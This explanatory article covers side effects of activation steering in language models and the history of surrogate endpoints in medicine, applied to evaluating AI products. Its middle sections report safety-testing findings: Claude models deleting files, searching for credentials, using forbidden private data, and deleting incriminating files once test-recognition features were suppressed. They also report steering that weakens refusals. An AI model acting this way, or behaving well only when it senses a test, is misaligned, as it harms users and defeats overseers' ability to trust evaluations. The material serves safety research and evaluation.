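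To check whether any push of this size would disturb a model, the researchers steered along random directions. The scores moved by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The median side effect was about 30 times as large, though this control was small. The side effects therefore seem to come from what the directions represent and not simply from the strength of the push.

Many of the side effects share a pattern. About 64% of the variation in the table lies along a single scale from brief answers to elaborate ones. A direction that makes the model explain more also tends to add examples, suggestions and background. But this scale leaves about half of the individual side effects mostly unexplained, including many of those on safety behaviors in the Gemma models.

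The grades are the weakest part of the study. A second language model ranked the answers in nearly the same order. But when one of the researchers graded samples for 15 behaviors without seeing the scores, the agreement met the team's standard for only four of those behaviors.

### Thoroughness, uncertainty and the limits of similarity

In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer mentions gaps in the evidence, while an answer that focuses on those gaps has less room for everything else. Among pairs of behaviors that each affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

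A forecast of side effects based on the similarity between directions is the same for steering thoroughness and measuring uncertainty as it is for the reverse, because *v · u* equals *u · v*. It can't get both right when the side effects have opposite signs. When Ong and colleagues tested forecasts on behaviors they had left out of the fitting, plain cosine similarity explained only 1% to 19% of the variation in side effects, depending on the model. The best of several refined versions explained 23%.

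Their own method treats the two behaviors differently. For the steered behavior it uses the direction *v*. For the measured behavior it uses a probe *r*, a set of numbers fitted to recognize that behavior from the activity four or five layers later. A third component, *W*, estimates how activity at the steered layer carries through to the later one:

predicted side effect = (W v) · r

The researchers fitted *W* and the probes on at most about 2,000 ordinary, unsteered answers per model, so the forecast takes far less work than building the full table.

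For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. Plain cosine similarity did almost as well, with 66% to 75% correct in its own top tenth, and the difference in each model was small enough to be due to chance. The new method was better at ranking the side effects of a new direction, and it also works for behaviors that have no usable direction. But its top tenth included only about a fifth of the side effects that turned out to be largest, so it can help a developer choose what to test first but can't replace testing.

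A direction's name is also a poor guide to its effects. Anthropic gives examples in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety testing. Researchers took coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and had it continue from just before that point. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A developer who steered a model to be calmer might not think to check whether it also took more destructive actions.

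In another session, the model had searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching, as expected, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognized the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased bad behavior and stronger amplification reduced it. Ong and colleagues found only slight curvature within the strengths they used, so their straight lines were reasonable there. However, a trend at low strength may not continue at higher strength.

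### Harmless aims and weaker refusals

Developers train models to refuse requests for help causing serious harm. Several papers from 2026 found that steering for an unrelated, harmless purpose can weaken those refusals.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two changes that a developer might reasonably want. They steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests and, separately, to answer in JSON, a format that software can read easily. Both changes worked. In Gemma-7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 69% to 81%. But the steered models also complied with more harmful requests, even though the researchers had used only harmless examples to find the steering directions. The researchers suggest that steering makes a model less likely to refuse in its first few words, and that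 the rest of the answer tends to follow from how it began.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of traits in six models. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were usually below 15 points for plainly worded requests and larger for requests worded to get around a refusal. Steering toward self-awareness tended to weaken refusals, while steering toward hostility to LGBTQ rights strengthened them but also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

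Steering is more directly dangerous when the direction comes from harmful training. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) took directions from models fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, and found that adding them to an ordinary model led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Li and colleagues thought the loss of refusal had a geometric explanation. Researchers can find a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. Steering against this direction makes refusals less likely. In five of the six models, the more similar a steering direction was to the refusal direction, the less often harmful requests succeeded, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. There was no such relationship in the smallest model.

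Ong and colleagues, by contrast, tested 46 to 51 steering directions per model and found no positive correlation between a direction's similarity to the refusal direction and the measured change in refusal. The estimates were slightly negative and compatible with zero. They warn that low similarity is not evidence that steering is safe.

Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement. But they measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues counted how often clearly harmful requests succeeded, and their strongest correlations came from wording meant to get around refusals. Ong and colleagues graded how strictly the models refused across all their prompts, most of which gave no reason to refuse. They also built their refusal direction differently and steered mostly everyday behaviors. The similarity may therefore predict what happens when someone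 tries to break a model's refusals but predict little about ordinary use. Nobody has yet tested this by applying both measurements to the same directions.

When Li and colleagues removed the overlap with the refusal direction from each steering direction, the changes in safety shrank by an average of only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap therefore causes some of the damage but is mostly a marker for it. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed.

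### Removing the part that weakens refusal

Two of the same group's researchers later found a much better correction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, stopped assuming that the standard refusal direction was the one to remove. They used an algorithm to search for a direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests, subject to two limits: the steering had to keep its intended effect, and the model could not refuse more harmless requests. If *r* is the direction it finds, with a length of 1, the corrected steering direction is

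v* = v − (v · r) r

The researchers tested this by steering three models toward self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven ways of making the requests.

| Model | No steering | Original steering | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
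|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected steering kept 88% to 113% of its intended effect on average. The results also held for three kinds of requests that the researchers had not used to find the direction. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests barely changed. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama refused up to about 4 percentage points more often than with the original steering.

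So steering doesn't have to cause a loss of refusal, but the harmful part lies close to parts worth keeping. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits in one experiment, the algorithm found a direction that made Llama refuse 50 percentage points more of the harmless requests. The correction also works because the researchers knew which side effect to look for and could measure it. It doesn't protect against changes in other behaviors that nobody thought to include, and a typical direction in Ong and colleagues' models had more than 20 side effects.

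### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Anthropic has used steering for a different purpose, to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test.

The concern came up in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One set of 100 invented scenarios gave the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well for that reason, its perfect score would be weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

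Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes an experiment in which researchers selected 14 directions that might be involved in recognizing a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting statements, such as a statement that a scenario is fictional and a statement that it is real. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time, at every word, and counted how often the model mentioned a test and how often it took a misaligned action, meaning the kind of harmful action the scenario invited.

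They adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without making the text incoherent, and excluded garbled responses. As a control, they steered ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the others.

| Test | Responses mentioning a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 scenarios) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
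| Sabotage of research (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first experiment, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, but suppressing only some of them led to misaligned actions. Suppressing the random features reduced the mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions. In one scenario, the model could delete files that revealed its own misconduct while the system would not record the deletion. Normally it refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for testing as opposed to conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

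Even with suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the research scenarios. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was much more sensitive to suppression and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that training had improved the model's behavior in ways that did not depend on recognizing tests, though recognition probably accounted for part of the improvement.

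The researchers also suppressed the directions in longer conversations, in which another model played the user and set up the situation. Suppressing two of them increased several kinds of bad behavior. The model became more likely to follow harmful instructions and easier to lead into wrongdoing, but it did not begin pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic repeated this kind of test on later models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It used three directions: one for recognizing a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring and one for behaving differently when observed. The controls were directions from sentence pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Suppressing each of the three directions moderately increased misaligned behavior, but it remained less common than in the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

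Cooperation with people trying to misuse the model rose most, while cooperation with harmful instructions from an application's developer rose less. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

### Did recognition keep the models well behaved?

The models may have behaved well partly because they recognized the tests. The controls support this reading, since suppressing unrelated features and directions had much less effect. Sonnet 4.5's results also support it. Suppression increased misaligned actions in the two tests that the model usually identified as tests, but not in the financial one, where it seldom did. With only three tests, this pattern could be a coincidence, or the financial scenarios may have been less likely to elicit misaligned actions whether or not the model recognized them as tests.

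Anthropic also looked for the same connection without steering, in 1,000 responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features was slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model would behave well. This evidence is weak, but it matters because the researchers had not interfered with the model.

The other reading, which Anthropic also considered, is that the intervention damaged something else. When the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files, it didn't reason about whether it should, as unsteered models usually do when they misbehave in such scenarios. The researchers suggested that steering might have pushed it into taking every available action without much thought, or weakened its reasoning generally. They also couldn't rule out that the directions combined recognition of tests with something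 related to good conduct, although none of the contrasting statements mentioned right or wrong.

The work on side effects makes this second reading more plausible. In both Claude models, the clearest increase was in compliance with harmful requests, which Xiong and colleagues and Li and colleagues had also found when steering other models for reasons unrelated to tests. Some of the features could also affect conduct in an obvious way. For example, a model with less activity for "fake or suspicious content" may be less suspicious of everything, including a dishonest instruction. The controls only partly address this, because a random feature or a sentence about a train probably has little to do with the scenario. Suppressing it may therefore disturb the model less than suppressing a feature the model is using.

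But a loss of suspicion doesn't explain every case. In one conversation, Sonnet 4.5 had access to private user data it was not allowed to use. With the suspicious-content feature suppressed, it wrote that using the data would break the rules, then used it anyway to get a better result.

Both readings are probably partly right. The random controls and the unsteered responses make it hard to believe that recognition played no part, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The 9% figure is the highest of 14 results, and selecting the highest tends to exaggerate an effect. One or two misaligned actions in 50 research scenarios could also easily be chance. However, the true effect could be larger than measured, because suppressing one direction may leave much of the model's recognition intact.

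### Suppression as a diagnostic test

Anthropic suppressed these features to reveal a weakness that ordinary testing might miss, not to improve the models, and the suppressed models behaved worse. Doctors similarly make the heart work harder in an exercise stress test to reveal a shortage of blood that doesn't show at rest, but they don't prescribe that strain as a treatment. Side effects matter in a diagnostic test mainly because they make the result harder to interpret, since patients don't have to live with them afterwards.

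Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be a very different use of suppression. It would remove the remarks that alerted researchers to the problem, but might only mask the model's recognition of tests. Models already recognize some tests without mentioning them. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into text and found signs of recognition in 7.6% of Claude Mythos Preview's turns in test conversations, most of them unspoken. The figure was about 0.3% in real coding sessions inside the company. Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, also describes significant rates of recognition that the model does not always put into words.

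After the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, Anthropic called for more realistic tests. If a scenario gave the model no reason to suspect a test, researchers could observe its behavior without altering its internal activity.

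## HDL cholesterol and HIV viral load as stand-ins for health

A more realistic test of a language model would still be a marker. Its score would be useful only if it reflected how the model behaves with real users, and someone would have to check that. Medicine has decades of experience with such checks. Higher levels of HDL cholesterol in the blood predict fewer heart attacks, but HDL has repeatedly failed as a surrogate endpoint. Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has worked well enough that regulators approve HIV drugs based on it.

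### Four drugs that raised HDL

Cholesterol travels through the blood inside particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries it into artery walls, where it builds up and can block the blood supply to the heart. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) can carry it away. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so many doctors call it "good" cholesterol.

A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles, so a drug that blocks it should raise HDL and lower LDL. Genetic evidence seemed to support the idea. According to *Obicetrapib*, a review of these drugs, researchers found in 1990 that people with an inherited lack of CETP had very high HDL and less coronary disease.

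Torcetrapib was the first CETP blocker to reach a large outcome trial, ILLUMINATE, which enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease or diabetes. All of them took a statin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL rose by 72% on torcetrapib, from 49 to 83 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). LDL fell by nearly 25% compared with placebo, according to *Unravelling HDL*.

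The investigators stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days, because 93 people on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on the statin alone. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* puts the increase at 0.4 percentage points for deaths and 1.2 for cardiovascular events. The increase in deaths is about one for every 220 people treated, compared with one for every 21 in CAST, so a much smaller trial would probably have missed it.

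Three more drugs in the same class went through outcome trials. The trials counted slightly different events, so the rates in different rows aren't directly comparable.

| Drug | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Cardiovascular events, drug | Cardiovascular events, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31% to 40% | Little change | 8.3% | 8.0% |
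| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 10.8% | 11.8% |

Neither dalcetrapib nor evacetrapib had an effect distinguishable from chance. Anacetrapib's trial found 9% fewer major coronary events over about four years, a small benefit that is unlikely to be due to chance, though some reviews, including *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond*, also count that drug as a failure. Its maker, Merck, still decided not to seek approval.

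The fall in other cholesterol is enough to explain anacetrapib's benefit. In an interview with Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, Ray, a specialist in heart disease prevention at Imperial College London, gives a rule of thumb from LDL trials: lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL reduces risk by 22%. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL, by 17 mg/dL. The rule then predicts a remaining risk of

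0.78^(17/38) ≈ 0.90

or a reduction of roughly 10%, close to the 9% in the trial. Doubling HDL seems to have added nothing.

Evacetrapib fits this explanation less well, because it lowered LDL cholesterol more and still had no benefit. Its trial lasted only about two years, and the drug reduced the number of LDL particles by much less than it reduced the cholesterol inside them. Either of these might explain the lack of benefit.

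### Why torcetrapib did harm

Torcetrapib raised blood pressure. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes an earlier trial in which systolic pressure rose by an average of 2.8 mmHg. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* attributes the rise to hormone-like effects on the body's salt balance that are unrelated to CETP. Torcetrapib raises blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP.

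This side effect may explain the extra deaths, but it can't easily explain the missing benefit. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a critique of the HDL theory, assumes that if the theory were right, the rise in HDL should have cut the risk by 75% and the fall in LDL should have cut the remaining risk by 25%. That would leave 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, times the risk on placebo. The actual risk of cardiovascular events was 1.25 times that on placebo. The side effect would therefore have had to multiply the risk by 1.25 ÷ 0.19, or more than six, which is not plausible for a small rise in blood pressure. Dalcetrapib, which didn't raise blood pressure, also failed.

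A smaller study of torcetrapib used ultrasound to measure plaque in the arteries of 910 patients. The drug had no benefit overall, but plaque shrank more in the quarter of patients whose HDL had risen most. That difference could have misled a hopeful doctor into crediting the rise in HDL. These patients may have been different to begin with, like the patients in CAST whose abnormal heartbeats were easily suppressed.

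### Genetic evidence on HDL

The inherited lack of CETP was weaker evidence that HDL protects the heart than it seemed. Gene variants that reduce CETP activity both raise HDL and lower LDL, so either change could explain the carriers' healthier hearts.

A better test uses genetic variants that raise HDL without changing LDL. People inherit such variants more or less at random, so comparing carriers with non-carriers resembles a randomized trial that began at conception. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) made this comparison in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*. One variant raised HDL by about 5.5 mg/dL. If HDL protected people as much as population studies suggested, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as non-carriers.

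The researchers also combined 14 genetic variants that affect HDL into one score. Genetically higher HDL was linked to a 7% lower risk of heart attack, which was compatible with no effect, whereas ordinary population studies linked higher HDL to a 38% lower risk. A similar score for LDL did predict heart attacks, at least as strongly as LDL itself. HDL therefore seems to be mostly a sign of other things that protect the heart, though the genetic data can't exclude a modest effect of its own.

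Niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL cholesterol by a different mechanism, did no better than the CETP drugs. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* describes two large trials in which adding niacin to a statin reduced neither cardiovascular disease nor deaths. The review suggests that the extra cholesterol may not have improved how the HDL particles function. The blood test measures how much cholesterol the particles contain, which is a poor guide to how well they remove it from arteries.

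Good genetic evidence doesn't guarantee that a drug will work either. Genetic studies strongly suggest that another particle, lipoprotein(a), causes heart disease. In November 2026, Campbell reported that pelacarsen, a drug designed to lower it, had not significantly reduced cardiovascular events in a trial of 8,323 patients. Ray still thinks the particle is a cause. He suggests that patients may need longer treatment, or that lowering it may help only people with very high levels or poorly controlled other risks. Genes act from birth, whereas people in a trial are treated for only a few years, after much of the damage has happened.

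### Obicetrapib and the return to LDL

A fifth CETP blocker, obicetrapib, is being brought to market as an LDL drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) lists its benefit as lower LDL cholesterol and doesn't mention HDL. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, reports LDL reductions of up to 40%. The European Commission approved it in September 2026 on condition that the company later supply the final results of an outcome trial, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026).

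That trial, PREVAIL, is still running. It began in March 2022 and enrolled more than 9,500 patients, according to MedPath's *NewAmsterdam's obicetrapib receives EMA validation for European review*. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* reports that the company expects an interim result in early 2027 and, if the trial continues after that, expects to complete it by the end of that year.

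Company executives have described the trends so far as encouraging, partly because the rate of cardiovascular events was lower than expected from the first year to the second. But they were looking at blinded data, which combine patients on the drug with those on placebo. A low combined rate may only mean that the patients were healthier than the company assumed. The agency also lists high blood pressure among the drug's most common side effects. This is a good reason to wait for the count of events, though it doesn't show that obicetrapib shares torcetrapib's fault.

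### CD4 counts and the Concorde trial

HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system. As their number falls, the patient becomes vulnerable to the infections and cancers that define AIDS. In the early 1990s doctors knew that a low CD4 count predicted illness and death, so it was natural to judge drugs by whether they raised the count.

Concorde tested whether people with HIV but no symptoms should start zidovudine (AZT), the first HIV drug, immediately or wait. The trial randomly assigned 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France to zidovudine or a placebo. Those on placebo could switch to zidovudine if they became ill or, after a rule change, if their CD4 count stayed low.

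After three months, the typical CD4 count had risen by 20 cells per cubic millimeter with immediate treatment and fallen by 9 with deferred treatment. The gap persisted but brought no clinical benefit. After three years, 92% of the immediate group were alive, compared with 94% of the deferred group, and 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died.

Ellenberg thought Concorde's preliminary results cast further doubt on CD4 counts as a surrogate, and noted that the counts vary a lot from one measurement to the next. But Concorde did not show that CD4 cells were unimportant. Zidovudine raised the counts only slightly, and when used alone it suppresses the virus only partly and for a limited time, because the virus becomes resistant. The early gain in cells may have been real but too small and short-lived to matter.

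### How viral load earned regulators' trust

In the mid-1990s, laboratories began to measure HIV directly by counting the copies of its genetic material in a milliliter of blood. Protease inhibitors arrived at about the same time. They block a different step in the virus's reproduction than zidovudine does, and doctors began to prescribe several drugs together so that the others would still work if the virus became resistant to one.

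In 2002, the FDA made its case for using viral load as a stand-in for health in guidance to drug companies. Researchers from companies, universities and government had pooled data from trials with more than 5,000 patients. Patients whose viral load fell more in the first 24 weeks were less likely to become ill or die. The link held for patients with high and low CD4 counts, whether or not they had taken HIV drugs before, and for different combinations of drugs.

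By itself, this evidence has the same weakness as the link between suppressed abnormal heartbeats and survival in CAST. Patients who take every tablet may have lower viral loads and look after themselves better in other ways. Trials that randomly assign people to stronger or weaker treatment avoid this problem. In a trial published in 1997, 1,156 patients received two older drugs with or without the protease inhibitor indinavir. Adding indinavir lowered viral load much further, and 6% of the patients who received it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who did not.

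In 2000, researchers who combined 16 trials of older HIV drugs, with about 13,000 participants, called both viral load and CD4 count imperfect surrogates. Two pairs of treatments could differ equally in their effect on a marker but unequally in their effect on illness. Regulators relied on viral load anyway, partly because waiting for deaths was becoming impractical as treatment improved. The FDA asked for about 24 weeks of lower viral load for provisional approval and about 48 weeks for full approval. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) lists viral load among the markers that both American and European regulators have used.

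A later trial, START, supports that decision. Like Concorde, it tested whether to treat people with HIV before their immune systems weaken, but it used drug combinations that reduce the virus to undetectable levels. Among 4,685 participants, 42 of those who started treatment immediately had a serious illness or died, compared with 96 of those who waited.

Viral load also has a biological advantage over HDL. The virus causes the disease, and HIV drugs of every class help mainly by stopping it from multiplying, so a single measurement captures most of their benefit. It doesn't capture side effects such as kidney damage, so regulators still require separate safety data.

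### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a formal definition of a good surrogate. In practice, researchers check four conditions within a trial:

- The treatment changes the marker.
- The treatment changes the clinical outcome.
- The marker predicts the outcome.
- Among patients with the same marker value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

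The last condition is the demanding one. If *T* is the treatment, *S* the marker and *Y* the outcome, it requires

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

A marker can fully stand in for a patient's health only if, once a doctor knows the marker, knowing which treatment the patient took doesn't improve the forecast. Markers can fail this test by missing a benefit. Ellenberg gives the example of interferon gamma, a drug that protected people with a rare immune disease from serious infections without affecting the laboratory markers that researchers had thought explained its benefit.

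A drug that harms by a second path fails the condition in the dangerous direction. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 untreated patients have a high level of some marker. Within a year, 20% of those with a high level die, compared with 10% of those with a low level. A drug reduces the number with a high level to 100, but also damages the kidneys, which kills another 6 in every 100 patients whatever their marker level. The deaths are then:

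- without the drug: 500 × 20% + 500 × 10% = 150
- with the drug, judging by the marker alone: 100 × 20% + 900 × 10% = 110
- with the drug, in fact: 100 × 26% + 900 × 16% = 170

Based on the marker alone, we would expect 40 fewer deaths, but the kidney damage adds 60. Checking Prentice's last condition would reveal the problem, because patients with a low marker die more often on the drug (16%) than without it (10%). Torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure may have caused harm in a similar way, separately from its effect on HDL cholesterol.

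A marker can mislead even when the treatment affects the outcome only through that marker. Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia proved this in 2007, when they named the surrogate paradox. Tyler VanderWeele wrote about the same problem in 2013. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his result as showing that a marker can rise and fall with the outcome and still give the wrong direction for a treatment's effect.

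This can happen when a drug improves the marker in people whose risk doesn't depend on it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have a 5% risk of death whatever their marker level. For the other 200, the risk is 50% if the marker is high and 10% if it is low. A drug improves the marker in the larger group and worsens it in the smaller one.

| Group | High marker, no drug | Deaths, no drug | High marker, with drug | Deaths, with drug |
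|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 for whom the marker doesn't matter | 400 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 200 for whom it does | 100 | 60 | 150 | 80 |
| **All 1,000** | **500** | **100** | **250** | **120** |

The drug halves the number of people with a high marker, but deaths rise by a fifth. There would have been no reason to suspect the marker beforehand, because without the drug, 14% of people with a high marker die, compared with 6% of those with a low one, and the marker does cause deaths in the smaller group.

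A fix for a language model could similarly reduce bad answers in ordinary chat, where they do little damage, but slightly increase them when the model controls software, where they do a lot. If most test questions were chat, the average score would still improve.

Prentice's last condition would fail here too, since among people with a high marker, 32% die on the drug and 14% die without it. But a researcher can only check the condition by counting deaths in both groups, and after doing so no longer needs the marker. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) makes this point about most methods of validating surrogates, which examine finished trials even though the risk lies in the next trial, where nobody will measure the outcome.

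### One point for each trial

Researchers can judge whether a marker will work for the next drug by looking at how well it worked for previous ones. They take many trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, and plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the marker on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a rising line, the marker has trial-level surrogacy, and a new drug's effect on the marker predicts its effect on patients fairly well. Researchers can also use the line to estimate the "surrogate threshold effect", the smallest improvement in the marker at which patients are likely to benefit.

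Across the four CETP drugs, the size of the increase in HDL did not track patients' outcomes. Evacetrapib raised HDL most and had no benefit, while torcetrapib raised it by about half as much and did harm. Four drugs are too few to establish a reliable trend, but their results give no reason to trust HDL as a marker. LDL has a much better record. Ray points out that lowering it by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one kind of drug. In July 2026, US regulators approved enlicitide, a tablet that lowers LDL by more than half, before the results of its outcome trial were available.

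Few markers have passed this test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 FDA studies of surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation with survival. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but doesn't say how strong the evidence is for each. Ciani and colleagues cite a comparison in which trials that used a surrogate as their main outcome overstated benefits by more than 40% relative to trials that measured what matters to patients.

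Even a line that fits past trials well can mislead if the next drug is different. Hsiao and Parast therefore assume that the relationship between marker and outcome will shift somewhat in the new trial. They estimate the usual size of this shift from earlier trials, simulate many versions of the new trial, and count how often the drug does harm. This gives a probability of the surrogate paradox, but the estimate is reliable only if the new drug departs from the line about as much as the old ones did.

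### Why agreement with human judges is not enough

Companies that build products on language models now face the same problem. They usually test a change, such as a new prompt or a different model, on a fixed set of tasks, often with another language model grading the answers. They can also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. An A/B test is slower, so it is tempting to release a change based on the graded test alone.

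*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to this decision. Schultzberg, who works at the music-streaming company Spotify, treats each product change as a clinical trial, the graded test result as the marker, and the A/B test result as the outcome. In one of his examples, a grader judges whether each reply from a customer-support assistant solves the problem, and the outcome is whether the customer manages without a human agent and doesn't return within seven days.

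Developers usually validate a grader by checking that it agrees with people about individual answers. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a change which raises the grades will also help customers, because a reply can satisfy both the grader and a human reviewer and still leave the customer stuck. Schultzberg also proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy are independent. In one construction, every change affects the outcome only through the marker, but raising the marker helps in half of the changes and hurts in the rest. Prentice's condition holds for every change, yet how much the next change raises the marker doesn't predict whether it will help.

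A grader that usually agrees with people can also get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose it recognizes 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate for the old and new versions, it shrinks every difference by the same factor, 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, which is harmless. But suppose it is slightly worse at recognizing good answers in the new version's style, and catches 87% of them. If the share of good answers really rises from 63% to 65%, the measured change is

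0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 percentage points

The improvement looks like a decline. Adding more test tasks would only make the wrong result more precise. Human labels can reveal this bias only if they cover answers from both versions.

### Ship, test or kill

Under Schultzberg's rule, a company ships a change without an A/B test if the change's test score makes the risk that it won't help users, or will harm them, acceptably low. The company drops the change if the chance of any benefit is equally low, and runs an A/B test in all other cases.

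In his worked example, past changes improved the test score by an average of 0.5 percentage points and the real outcome by 0.05. The true effects on the test explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users. For a new change with a measured gain of *x* points, the forecast is

expected effect on users = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points around it. If the company accepts a 10% risk, the expected effect must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which requires a gain of 2.94 points on the test. The company would kill changes that score below −3.02. Even with this fairly strong relationship, only 14% of changes ship and 6% die without an A/B test, so about four in five still need one.

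The company has to estimate the relationship from its own records, and random error in past results makes that relationship look weaker than it is. In the example, the test would appear to explain 24% of the variation in a simple correlation, instead of 60%. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known amount of measurement error.

Mixing different kinds of changes can create the opposite error. Suppose new models greatly improve both the test score and the outcome, while small wording changes improve neither. A plot of all these changes will slope upward, even if the test score doesn't predict which models or which wordings are better. In one of Schultzberg's constructions, the test explains none of the variation within either kind of change but 81% when they are combined. The equivalent mistake in medicine would be to trust HDL because drugs that also lowered LDL happened to work.

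He tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, 183 changes of headline remained, one from each experiment. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and he compared these ratings with how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, yet the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. Under the rule, a new headline could ship without an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 would have gone to a test.

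The example shows that precise measurement doesn't help when a marker tracks the wrong thing, and that the rule calls for more experiments when a marker is useless. It doesn't show that graded tests generally fail, because Schultzberg chose a rating for clarity, and a headline can attract clicks by holding something back. Clicks are also only a marker of what readers want. An A/B test that counts clicks or revenue would miss a change that misled its users.

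### Random audits after release

Once a company starts using the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores, so it no longer sees the outcomes that would show whether the rule still works. If high scores stop leading to real improvements, the harm will come from changes that the company shipped without a test.

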